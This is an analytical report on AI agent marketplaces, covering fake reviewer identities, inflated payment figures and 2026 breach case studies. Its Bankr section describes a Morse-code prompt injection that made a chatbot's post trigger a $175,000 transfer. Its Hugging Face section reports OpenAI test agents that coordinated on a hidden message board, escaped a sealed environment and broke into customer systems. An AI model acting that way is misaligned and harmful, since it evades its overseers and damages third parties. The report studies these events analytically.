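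ERC-8004 forbids an agent's registered owner from rating it, but the owner can still rate it from a new wallet. A new wallet first needs a little money for transaction fees, and the blockchain records that deposit. Xiong and colleagues looked up who had made the first deposit into each reviewer's wallet, then who had first funded that funder, and so on. They grouped reviewers with the same original funder, even across blockchains, and flagged them as Sybils.

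A shared funder alone does not prove shared control. If an exchange pays out withdrawals from an ordinary account, two strangers who use that exchange could be put in the same group. Xiong and colleagues excluded deposits from smart contracts (programs on a blockchain) for a similar reason, but the flagged groups are still only candidates.

The behaviour of the largest groups suggests coordination. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 feedback records on 312 agents, about three-quarters of all feedback there. Most of these records gave a score of exactly 70. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of these wallets then became inactive. The main test ignores deposits from contracts, so it can miss Sybils. It can also flag unrelated reviewers.

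On Base and BNB Smart Chain, most rated agents have no feedback left once records from reviewers flagged as Sybils are removed. For agents that also had feedback from other reviewers, Xiong and colleagues compared scores with and without the flagged records. The flagged feedback had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain, and made almost no difference on Base. Some Sybil operators may be generating activity in the hope of a reward rather than to influence scores, but their ratings can still mislead buyers.

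### Does the money leave the payer's own cluster?

Payments could be better evidence than ratings that an agent has customers, since a customer has to spend money. But payment totals vary widely depending on how they are counted. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* gives totals for the same 30 days of $24 million according to the x402 website, $3 million according to blockchain data, and $1.6 million without wallets that paid themselves or passed money in circles. The data company Bitquery counted every payment of the x402 form on five blockchains in August 2026 and got a total of $2.6 billion. A single contract for moving money between blockchains accounted for 88 per cent of that total. Agents on Base and Polygon made 71 per cent of the payments but moved only about $57,000.

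Ling and colleagues counted only payments made in USDC, a digital dollar, and submitted by one of 30 known facilitators. A facilitator is a payment service that passes the payer's signed instruction to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee. The usual signs of fake trading, such as regular timing and identical small amounts, are of little use because real agents' payments show them too, so Ling and colleagues checked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets.

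The researchers first looked up who funded the paying wallets. If a funder supplied almost no wallets except those that paid one recipient, they put the funder, wallets and recipient into one cluster. They also linked wallets whose addresses shared an ending too unusual to be chance. Sharing an exchange or another service with many unrelated customers did not count as a link. They then sorted each payment into one of three classes.

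| Class | Test | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet pays itself, or no money ever leaves the cluster | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and recipient are in the same cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer has no known cluster | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

Three wallets account for nearly all the fictitious payments. They paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of one another. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reported 138 million payments on Base. That is close to the total that Ling and colleagues found, so about a fifth of the payments Grigera Naón reported may be wallets paying themselves.

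Ling and colleagues put the value of independent trade between about $188,000 and $20.3 million. The upper figure includes everything they could not prove fictitious. The lower figure covers only unattributed payments to services in a public catalogue run by Coinbase. Neither is an estimate of the most likely value. Even the lower figure may be too high, because some buyers and sellers may have undetected links.

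Ling and colleagues also trained a statistical model on human judgements of 500 payers. The model classed 88 per cent of the payers behind the unattributed payments as behaving like manufactured traffic. They acknowledge that the human judges may have mistaken real agents for scripts, and that the model would repeat those mistakes.

### Could internal payments be ordinary bookkeeping?

Suppose a company manages wallets for 300 customers' agents. It tops up the wallets from its own account, the agents pay the company's address for data, and the company moves that money back to its account. It bills the customers by card and pays the data suppliers by bank transfer, so the blockchain records only money moving in a circle, even though every purchase is real.

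This could describe the largest internal cluster, whose operator, lnpay, advertises a payment gateway. Ling and colleagues cite lnpay's product page as an example of how such custodians fund wallets. The operator put $40 or $50 into each of 337 wallets. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which sent 98.3 per cent of what it received back to the original funder.

Ling and colleagues compare internal payments to entries in a card processor's internal ledger, which nobody counts as merchants adopting a new way to pay. They do not claim that the payments are fake. Their comparison is a good reason not to treat 31.6 million payments as evidence of many independent businesses. It does not answer the objection for anyone measuring demand, because the 300 customers in the example are real buyers. Internal payments are therefore best treated as unknown demand.

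Some wallets were clustered only because they share a funder. Treating all of these wallets as unrelated lowers the combined share of fictitious and internal payments from 85 to 72 per cent. Further blockchain evidence could help show whether the wallets belong together, but invoices or delivery records would be needed to show whether there are customers behind them.

In principle, the objection also applies to four clusters in the fictitious class that returned all their money, since a custodian might do that too, but they account for only about 1 per cent of payments. The rest of the class consists of wallets paying themselves, and it is hard to see what a custodian would record that way.

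### What sellers earn, and whether their buyers are agents

In June 2026 the Coinbase catalogue listed 25,163 paid resources on Base, but they led to only 811 distinct payment addresses. Two mass producers of listings accounted for 77 per cent of the catalogue and had earned about $2,234 between them. Of the 811 addresses, 624 had ever received a payment, and their median lifetime revenue was $3.96. Only 249 had earned at least $10, and 97 at least $100.

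Half of the recipients who ever got paid have therefore earned less than the price of a sandwich, and some of that money may have come from their own clusters. This is strong evidence that few sellers could live on these payments, but weaker evidence that they are failing, because Ling and colleagues did not measure costs and some listings were probably tests. Levine points out that companies such as Firecrawl, which charges a cent per query for collecting web pages, also accept cards. For them, x402 may be a small extra source of income.

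The payment system runs partly on subsidies. Ling and colleagues estimate that facilitators paid about $356,000 in transaction fees for all 136.7 million payments, although a second method gave $143,000. About two-thirds of the money covered fees on payments by a few large operators. Bitquery found that only one processor charged for its services, and that processor earned $59,295 in August.

Jin and colleagues are more optimistic about demand. They describe x402 on Base as an active market, with 11.64 million payments in 30 days worth $639,049, or about 5.5 cents each. They count 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers by wallet address, but one operator can create many addresses. They did not test whether buyers and sellers were independent, so a few large clusters of addresses could account for most of the activity.

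A payment also does not show whether the buyer is an AI agent or an ordinary script. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis by the blockchain company TRM Labs, starts with $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains since May 2025. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers leaves $25.6 million. Hodge estimates that agents paid between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of this amount, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million.

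The larger share includes any payer whose payments varied in size and averaged less than a dollar. This excludes the freight importer's agent, because it spends three dollars at a time. To count towards the smaller share, a payer also had to keep up this pattern for months and either pay several sellers or appear in an ERC-8004 registry. Appearing in a registry is weak evidence, given how little a registration proves. Hodge acknowledges that both figures leave out agents that keep buying one service at a fixed price.

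### From cheap identities to apparent customers

New wallets cost almost nothing, so one operator can create many reviewers. In these studies, ratings from such reviewers make up most of the reputation data on two of the three blockchains. An agent with 100 ratings looks as though it has had 100 customers, but on Base, 95 per cent of feedback came from reviewers with no record of an x402-style payment. Anyone who treats the number of ratings as a sign of demand will therefore probably overestimate demand badly.

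Payment counts can mislead even without false ratings. An operator with many wallets and free transactions can raise its count by sending money among them, and may want to because public rankings list services by number of payments. Cheap wallets therefore help inflate both ratings and payment counts, but nobody has checked whether the same operators do both.

This weakens one of the remedies that Xiong and colleagues recommend, requiring every rating to refer to a completed payment. A fraudster who praises his own agent would only be paying himself, while someone smearing a competitor would have to pay that competitor. The rule would therefore discourage false criticism more than false praise, unless the registry also checked that the payment had left the reviewer's cluster.

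Harm to buyers has so far only been inferred. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for safer payments, warns that an agent that decides to pay directly from a reputation score may risk an unlimited sum, because the registry sets no limit on what a score can unlock. Xiong and colleagues found that paid agents on Base had received a median of $0.70, 259 times the cost of a rating there. This suggests that manipulation could be profitable, but past income does not show how much a fraudster could steal. They did not investigate whether anybody lost money and leave that to future work.

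Inflated ratings become an economic failure only when buyers lose money or honest sellers stop selling, and neither study tracked whether this happened. None of the three groups looked for a feedback loop in which such losses lead to more false identities, and their data don't show one.

### Faults that developers report

Public code repositories can reveal security problems before they cause harm. Jin and colleagues collected 2,275 reports from 117 projects that combine AI agents with blockchains. Two language models classified the relevant ones independently, and a third settled disagreements. This left 377 reports of concrete problems in 75 projects. The most common problem was a missing security control, found in 118 reports. Only nine reports concerned payment faults.

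One report described a tool that let an agent run any command on the host computer. Another described a server that wrote its login credentials into ordinary log files. Some programs could deliver work without being paid, and another rejected a valid payment. In one project, the software saved an agent's finished work even if the payment had failed, until the developers changed it to take payment before the work began.

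Jin and colleagues then looked at how the projects had responded. An administrative response means somebody labelled, transferred or closed the report without fixing the problem. A few cases were unclear, and one security report was no longer accessible.

| Type of fault | Reports | Fix or useful guidance | Administrative response only | No visible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing security controls | 117 | 55 | 36 | 24 |
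| Poor monitoring or diagnosis | 68 | 42 | 19 | 6 |
| Logins and signatures | 33 | 19 | 6 | 6 |
| Payments | 9 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

More than half of the security reports therefore led to no visible repair. This could reflect weak governance, though developers may have fixed some faults privately or judged them harmless. The counts also don't measure how common each fault is, because popular projects attract more reports and a missing safeguard in public code is easier to spot than a failed payment between two strangers. To test the link from governance to security, researchers would have to compare later break-ins at projects that fixed such faults with those at similar projects that did not, but Jin and colleagues had no data on break-ins.

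### Why payment totals cannot show the effect of a breach

With daily payment records going back to 2025, it is tempting to look up the date of a breach and see whether trade fell. On Base, that would mostly measure the plans of a few operators. Ling and colleagues found these large changes in the number of payments per day:

| Date | Change in daily payments | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2025 | +1,460,000 | People rushed to buy a new digital token, PING |
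| 13 November 2025 | +1,958,000 | The three wallets began paying themselves |
| 28 November 2025 | −1,792,000 | The same wallets stopped |
| 1 January 2026 | −684,000 | The largest facilitator began charging a fee |
| 9 June 2026 | +395,000 | One payer began paying one recipient |

On the chart, a marketplace breach announced on 28 November would have appeared to cause a catastrophic loss of trust, and one announced on 9 June would have appeared to increase business. Even the January fall could have come from either the new fee or several operators winding down their campaigns within days of it.

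A real effect could also go unnoticed. Suppose payments between independent parties are the 15 per cent of all payments that Ling and colleagues could not attribute to a cluster, and a breach stops 30 per cent of them. Total payments would fall by only 4.5 per cent, or about 6,500 a day from the average of about 145,500 in the first half of 2026. A single pair of wallets could hide that fall by adding 395,000 payments.

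The number of payers is not a safe substitute, because it can make a market look as if it is collapsing while payments per payer are booming. Between October and December 2025, the number of payers per month fell from 175,234 to 46,791, but payments per payer rose from 23 to 920.

A better study would first exclude payments within clusters, then compare the breached marketplace with a similar one that had no breach. If independent purchases fell from 1,000 to 700 a week at the first and from 1,000 to 900 at the second, the estimated effect would be a loss of 200 purchases a week. This estimate assumes that the breach did not affect the second marketplace. If the second gained 50 of the purchases that the first lost, the true effect would be a loss of only 150. Researchers could repeat the calculation for many dates without a breach, as Ling and colleagues did for 159 ordinary days, to see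 how often a change of that size happens on such dates.

Payment records alone would not show whether the breach led to further failures. Purchases could fall because buyers were frightened, because the seller closed its service for repairs, or because an operator shut down a campaign. Only the seller's accounts could show whether lost revenue then reduced its spending on security.

### Agents that pay by card or through a company account

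The three studies omit most company purchases, which leave no trace on a public blockchain. An importer's agent might use a company card, or draw on an account the importer already has with the data firm. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* describes separate standards for agents that pay by card, including the Trusted Agent Protocol and Visa Intelligent Commerce.

Gong (2026) explains in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that before a software agent can trade in conventional finance, somebody has to open an account for it, pass identity and money-laundering checks, and agree who is liable for its actions. Blockchains let software trade without those steps, so they are convenient for experiments, but the agents that trade on them are an unrepresentative sample.

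False identities are probably rarer where a bank has to approve every account, so the Sybil rates on Base would be a poor guide to card payments. Other problems could be worse with cards. A stolen login to a company account might expose far more money than a wallet that holds $50. Visa also warns that card dispute rules are designed for purchases at human speed, with one clear order to examine. If agents make thousands of purchases an hour through other agents, there is no established way to undo one that went wrong.

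## Case reports of breaches and what followed

A case report can trace a single breach step by step, showing effects that payment totals hide. Five incidents from 2026 involved networks of AI agents. In the table, "missing" means no figure was available.

| Incident | Initial failure | Who stopped trading or cut off access | Use or prices afterwards | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agoragentic, 2 March | One seller ran 30 false buyers | The marketplace banned the seller and suspended the buyers | Missing | Accounts removed by 12 March; effect on trade missing |
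| Bankr, 4 May | A bot took a chatbot's post for a payment order | Missing | Fees for May were far above April's | 80% of the money came back; date missing |
| Bankr, 19 May | An attacker got into 14 wallets | Bankr halted all transactions | Fees fell 68% from May to June | Date of restart missing |
| Moltbook, 31 January | Anyone could read and change the database | The platform restarted on 3 February | Activity reached new peaks within two weeks | About three days |
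| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's agents broke in from a test environment | Hugging Face cut off the intruders | Missing | Intruders removed after two and a half days; effect on customers missing |

### Thirty buyers controlled by one seller

Agoragentic, a marketplace where agents buy services from one another, opened on 28 February 2026 and later published its own account of a fraud. On 2 March a seller called Revenue Cell 27b3 listed 15 services at one cent per call. Within four hours its operator had opened 30 buyer accounts, eight of them in 34 seconds, and these bought only from Revenue Cell. Agoragentic counts 6,039 such purchases, although its breakdown adds up to 6,052. Either figure is about 96 per cent of all purchases on the platform, since all other sellers together had 242.

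The false purchases by one operator inflated both Revenue Cell's reputation and the marketplace's total revenue. Revenue Cell gained its reputation because a seller reached the "Audited" level after 100 successful calls, no matter who made them. Total revenue rose to $63.67, of which only $2 to $3 was genuine, and Agoragentic used the inflated totals on its homepage and in growth reports. The blockchain studies had found inflated ratings and payment counts but had not established whether the same operators produced both.

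The fraud was cheap. The seller received 0.95 cents of every cent that a false buyer paid, so the operator lost only the 5 per cent that the marketplace apparently kept as commission. At that rate, the 100 calls needed for "Audited" status cost 5 cents, and all 6,039 calls cost about $3. Commission on the genuine sales would have been 15 cents at most. A marketplace in this position earns nearly all its income from the fraud, which gives it a reason not to investigate closely. Agoragentic nevertheless found the accounts in a routine audit.

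Agoragentic could have found the false accounts sooner. It had already written five fraud detectors, including one for clusters of such accounts, but nobody had connected them to the program that runs scheduled jobs. In this small, well-documented case, a governance failure let an identity failure continue. The marketplace has since switched the detectors on, banned the seller, kept its $5 deposit and emptied all 31 wallets. It also excludes banned accounts from its public figures, and maintains that this alone would have prevented the inflated reputation. But the exclusion works only after somebody has identified and banned the accounts, so a new group of false buyers could still build up a seller's reputation until a detector caught them.

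The harm to others is unknown. Agoragentic reports that no other user lost money, but not whether any genuine buyer chose Revenue Cell because of its reputation, whether honest sellers left, or whether genuine purchases changed after the ban. The evidence therefore shows that false identities led to false figures, but not that these caused any economic failure. Agoragentic also has a commercial interest in saying that the books stayed accurate and that it has closed every gap, so these assurances are harder to believe than its embarrassing admissions.

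### A chatbot's post taken for a payment order

Bankr lets people trade and send cryptocurrency by writing posts on the social network X. It creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its bot, including that of Grok, xAI's chatbot. On 4 May 2026 an attacker sent Grok a message in Morse code. Grok posted the decoded text, which tagged Bankr's bot, and the bot executed it as a payment order, transferring about $175,000 worth of a digital token out of Grok's wallet.

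According to ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection*, the attacker had first given Grok's wallet a membership pass that expanded its transfer permissions. Checking the sender would not have helped, because the post did come from Grok. The bot treated the post as a payment instruction, although Grok was repeating someone else's words and had no authority from its owner to pay anyone. A limit on transfers could have stopped the payment even after this mistake. This is therefore a real case of an identity failure leading to a separate security failure. ThreatCluster also reports that 80 per cent of the money was returned after the attacker had been identified and contacted. Blockchain transfers are generally final, so identifying the attacker probably made it possible to recover this money, about $140,000.

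On 19 May an attacker got into 14 other Bankr wallets and took roughly $150,000. Bankr halted all transactions and promised to repay the victims. *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* (2026) treats the two thefts as separate incidents. They had different victims and were 15 days apart, but it is less clear whether they had the same cause. Yu Xian, the founder of the security company SlowMist, attributed the second theft to the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot. However, Bankr warned victims that the attacker might have the secret phrases that unlock their wallets and told them to scan their computers for malicious software, which fits stolen keys better than a misread post.

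If Yu Xian is right, Bankr had not fixed a weakness that had already led to a $175,000 loss, and a governance failure contributed to the second theft. If the attacker stole keys, the second theft may have been unrelated to the first. The amount stolen is also uncertain. SlowMist found about $440,000 at three addresses it linked to the attacker, but some of that money may have come from elsewhere.

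DefiLlama, a company that tracks cryptocurrency businesses, publishes monthly estimates of the fees that Bankr and its users earn.

| Month in 2026 | Fees |
|---|---|
| February | $11.34 million |
| March | $1.60 million |
| April | $1.11 million |
| May | $8.56 million |
| June | $2.71 million |
| July | $2.81 million |
| August | $1.65 million |
| September | $3.45 million |
| October | $1.00 million |

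Bankr's fees fell by 68 per cent from May to June, but this may not reflect a loss of trust, because drops of this size are not unusual for Bankr. Of the 13 other monthly changes between August 2025 and October 2026, three were larger falls, two of them before either theft (December 2025 and March 2026) and one in October 2026. June's fees were also more than twice April's, so by this measure business did not fall below its level before the thefts until October.

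The monthly total for May covers the 18 days before the halt and the 13 days from 19 May, when it began. DefiLlama also offers daily values, which could show whether the fall began that day. But they would still be an imperfect measure of trust in Bankr's wallets, because the fees come mainly from tokens launched through Bankr, and people can presumably trade these without keeping money in a Bankr wallet.

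We can learn little more from the price of Bankr's own token. DefiLlama's *BankrCoin (BNKR) Price* puts the peak at $0.0012 on 10 February, three months before the first theft. According to *BankrCoin*, a profile of the token, it was worth about $0.0006 on 1 June, and by November it had fallen to about $0.0002. We don't have the price on the day before the halt, which would matter most.

DefiLlama estimates Bankr's own revenue in May at $3.42 million. Repaying $150,000 for the thefts would have taken about 4 per cent of that, so the refunds are unlikely to have forced Bankr to cut its security spending. By November, fees had dropped to about $210,000 over 30 days. A slow decline would fit the illustrative trust loop described earlier, in which a marketplace deteriorated over most of a year, but it would also fit fading interest in new tokens. We would need Bankr's security budget and a record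 of any later breaches to distinguish between the two explanations.

### More activity on Moltbook after the breach

Moltbook is a discussion site where AI agents write posts and comment on them. It opened on 27 January 2026, and within days the security company Wiz discovered that anyone on the internet could read and change its database. According to Fortune (2026), outsiders could obtain the access keys of 1.5 million agents and see over 35,000 email addresses. They could also read thousands of private messages, a few of which contained credentials for other services.

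The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that access keys serve as an agent's proof of identity. Anyone with a key could therefore post in that agent's name, and Wiz's researchers confirmed that they could alter live posts. A single security failure had made 1.5 million identities unreliable, which is strong evidence that security failures can cause identity failures. It is unknown whether a criminal ever used the keys.

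The database also revealed an identity problem that the breach had not caused. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only 17,000 people, or about 88 each, and that the site had no way to tell an AI agent from a person with a script. Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, calls the breach a symptom of an "institutional vacuum". The lack of checks is consistent with that view, but a company with plenty of rules can also misconfigure a database, so the case alone does not show that missing governance caused the breach.

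Several research groups were already collecting Moltbook's posts, so its activity is far better documented than Bankr's.

| Date in 2026 | Activity | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | About 400 posts | |
| 30 January | About 7,400 posts | The site became widely known |
| 31 January | 38,732 posts | Breach |
| 3 February | | Restart |
| 4–6 February | Up to 2.2 million comments a day | New instructions told agents to check the site every 30 minutes |
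| 11–12 February | Up to 148,897 posts a day | |
| 10 March | No visible change | Meta bought Moltbook |

The January figures come from *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) and *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), and the February figures come from *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026). They are not fully consistent. For mid-February, *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* reports 3,600 to 4,400 posts on a full day, less than a thirtieth of the peak that Zerhoudi and colleagues report. Moltbook deleted a lot of spam, mostly cryptocurrency promotions, and the groups collected their data at different times, which may explain part of the gap.

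Moltbook stayed active after the breach. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes a burst of activity that settled at a high level. Zerhoudi and colleagues count 24,478 new agents in the week before 8 February and 68,629 in the week after, although some of these were probably spam accounts. These longer records contradict *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which was written in under three weeks and states that Moltbook "had largely wound down by February 6".

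Of the agents that Zerhoudi and colleagues classify as having stopped, the largest group was last active on 1 and 2 February, just after the exposure. The researchers attribute this to a wave of agents that people set up during the excitement and then abandoned. It may instead be an effect of the breach, if the restart invalidated some old keys and their owners did not bother to get new ones. Checking whether these agents tried to log in after 3 February could separate the two explanations.

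Activity is a poor measure of trust on a site like Moltbook. An agent there downloads a list of instructions from the site at regular intervals and carries them out. It will keep posting after a breach unless its owner removes Moltbook from its schedule, and the owner may not have heard about the breach. Changes to the instructions can also change activity substantially. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote them to tell agents not to post merely because some time had passed, and posts per day then fell by 48 per cent. An analyst who did not know about the rewrite might have attributed the drop to a scandal.

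Moltbook's attempts to control agents' behaviour had mixed results. A limit on what new agents could do on their first day cut their activity by 88 per cent. On 25 February the site began setting agents a mathematical puzzle before publishing their posts, and in the following week the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3 to 15.6 per cent. The puzzles may not have caused the increase, because Moltbook relaxed its rules on following other agents at the same time.

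Meta bought Moltbook 38 days after the breach. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which covers 78 days, finds no detectable break in posts or comments around that date. The purchase suggests that a severe breach does not always destroy an agent network's economic value. However, Meta may have wanted the staff or the name more than the network, and nobody knows what it would have paid without the breach. Moltbook was also a place to talk, so its survival is weak evidence about whether buyers would return to a marketplace where they could lose money.

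Activity did decline over a longer period. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports a total of 2.36 million posts by 29 March, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports collecting 4.19 million by 6 October. That is roughly 38,000 posts a day in the first two months and 9,600 a day in the next six, although the later collection may be less complete. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* describes the early peak as a temporary effect of the launch. The breach is unlikely to be the main cause of the decline, which was slow and began weeks afterward.

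### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

People attacked or exposed Bankr and Moltbook, but AI agents carried out the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off. According to OpenAI's technical report, their coordination began in May, when agents began to communicate through an internal store of software packages. In early July they compromised the store and caused an outage. They then used another weakness to leave the test environment and break into Hugging Face.

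*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the agents' first recovered action to 9 July and their entry into Hugging Face's main systems to 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. By then they had carried out about 17,600 actions and reached five customer datasets, among other things.

Wu and colleagues cite an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, which found that roughly 1,200 agents left more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. These numbers suggest contagion, but OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to one internal research model, so many agents may have chosen the same strategy because they shared a model and a task. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the agents found the board through a hidden channel or independently from the same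 clues.

Running the same agents with and without the board would help distinguish contagion from a common cause. It would also cover much more than the single handoff in Wu and colleagues' RogueHandoff-20 benchmark.

The clearest link in this case is from identity to governance. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew an autonomous agent had attacked it but not whose. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement without being able to name anyone. OpenAI identified its own models on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face had cut them off. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

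*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' uneven disclosures at the end of July. OpenAI's fuller report then revealed that there had been warning signs for two months. If managers noticed the messages in May and let the tests continue, a governance failure led to the security failure, but if nobody noticed them, the fault lay in monitoring.

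On 23 July, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and named the incident as an example of the danger. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's draft is dated 13 July, three days before anyone outside the companies knew of the intrusion. The incident therefore cannot have prompted the bill, though it may have helped to promote it. The bill would exempt events during "structured testing" from its reporting duty. The intrusion grew out of a test, so it's debatable whether OpenAI would have had to report it.

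None of this shows whether customers changed their behaviour. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) apologises for disruption and advises users to replace their access keys, but gives no figures on departures, downloads or lost business. Hugging Face could easily publish how many users replaced their keys in the week after 16 July, compared with an ordinary week. That would measure how cautious users became, though not how many left.

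Evidence on agent commerce is also missing. The most carefully sorted x402 payment series ends on 23 June, about two weeks before the intrusion began. In a longer series, a few wallets would cause large swings.

### Breaches at services run by people

Recent breaches have had widely varying effects on services with human customers, though one might expect these services to suffer more than those used by scheduled agents, which cannot take fright. SecondFi, a cryptocurrency wallet provider, announced its closure on 22 July 2026 after a theft that PYMNTS's *Crypto Wallet SecondFi Shutters After $2.4 Million Theft* (2026) put at $2.4 million. The reported loss later grew to $21 million. Lyon (2026), in *SecondFi offers $8 for every unrecoverable NFT lost in $21M hack*, describes a recovery website for victims that opened on 7 October after several delays.

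Polymarket, where people bet on future events, suspended trading on its international platform after an attack on 29 October. The company said it had fully refunded 95 per cent of the affected wallets by the next afternoon. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Says 95% of Attack-Hit Wallets Were Fully Refunded* puts the refund programme at $3.9 million, more than the first estimate of the loss that closed SecondFi. Whether a breach becomes an economic failure may depend less on the sum stolen than on whether the company can cover it. Bankr's position was closer to Polymarket's, with a reported loss of about 4 per cent of one month's revenue.

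A closure after a breach can also have another cause. BounceBit permanently shut down its own blockchain after a theft of about $3 million. White's *BounceBit exploited for $3 million, announces shutdown and migration* explains that the blockchain was built on software that its developers had discontinued in May, which made the flaw hard to repair. BounceBit reissued its tokens on a larger blockchain, a move it might have made later even without the theft.

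Users may also return after a long interruption. THORChain, an exchange without a central operator, was offline for about a month and restarted around 22 June. THORChain's *State of the Network* (2026) reports that within about a week trading volume was "climbing back into familiar ranges". That is much faster than the recovery in the illustrative trust loop. However, the report comes from the exchange itself, and the early volume might reflect orders delayed by the shutdown rather than a full return of trust.

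### Why use may fall after a breach that did not cause the fall

In all these cases, the comparison is between the same service before and after an event. An event study also compares the service with similar services or with many ordinary periods, as suggested earlier for payment records. The comparison of Bankr's monthly fees is a crude event study of a single service. It could not detect a moderate loss of customers, because Bankr's fees vary so much even without an event.

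Popularity makes the problem worse because it can lead to both a breach and a later decline in use. Moltbook's posts rose from 400 to 7,400 a day when the public discovered it, and the breach came a day later. Security researchers and thieves are drawn to services that are popular and hold a lot of money. A service at an exceptional peak will usually be less busy a few months later, with or without a breach. If use of new services halves within three months of their peak, and breaches tend to happen at the peak, then use will halve after a typical breach even if no customer cares about security. To correct for this, a researcher would have to compare Moltbook with a site that became popular just as fast and had no breach.

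Newsworthiness also affects which cases become widely known. DefiLlama (2026) recorded 99 hacks of cryptocurrency services in the second quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter so far. Two of them accounted for over 80 per cent of the money stolen. Bankr's losses were tiny by comparison, but a theft by Morse code is unusual enough that it can attract coverage despite its size.

News coverage can make breaches seem much more ruinous than they are. If 10 of 100 breaches ruin the service, and journalists cover nine of those 10 but only nine of the other 90, a reader will find 18 cases and conclude that half of all breaches are ruinous, when the true share is a tenth. Company reports have the opposite bias. THORChain and Agoragentic were still in business to describe their recoveries, whereas a small agent marketplace that closes after a fraud may leave no account of what happened.

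DefiLlama's records would allow a fairer sample, because the company tracks both hacks and, for many services, daily fees. A researcher could match every service hacked in the quarter with one of similar size, age and recent growth that was not hacked, then compare the two groups' fees over the next six months to estimate the average effect of a hack. Repeating the comparison separately for services that did and did not refund their users would give a first idea of whether refunds limit the damage, although richer services are also more likely to pay them. The sample would exclude Moltbook and Hugging Face, which do not depend on blockchain fees, and any breach that its victims kept secret.
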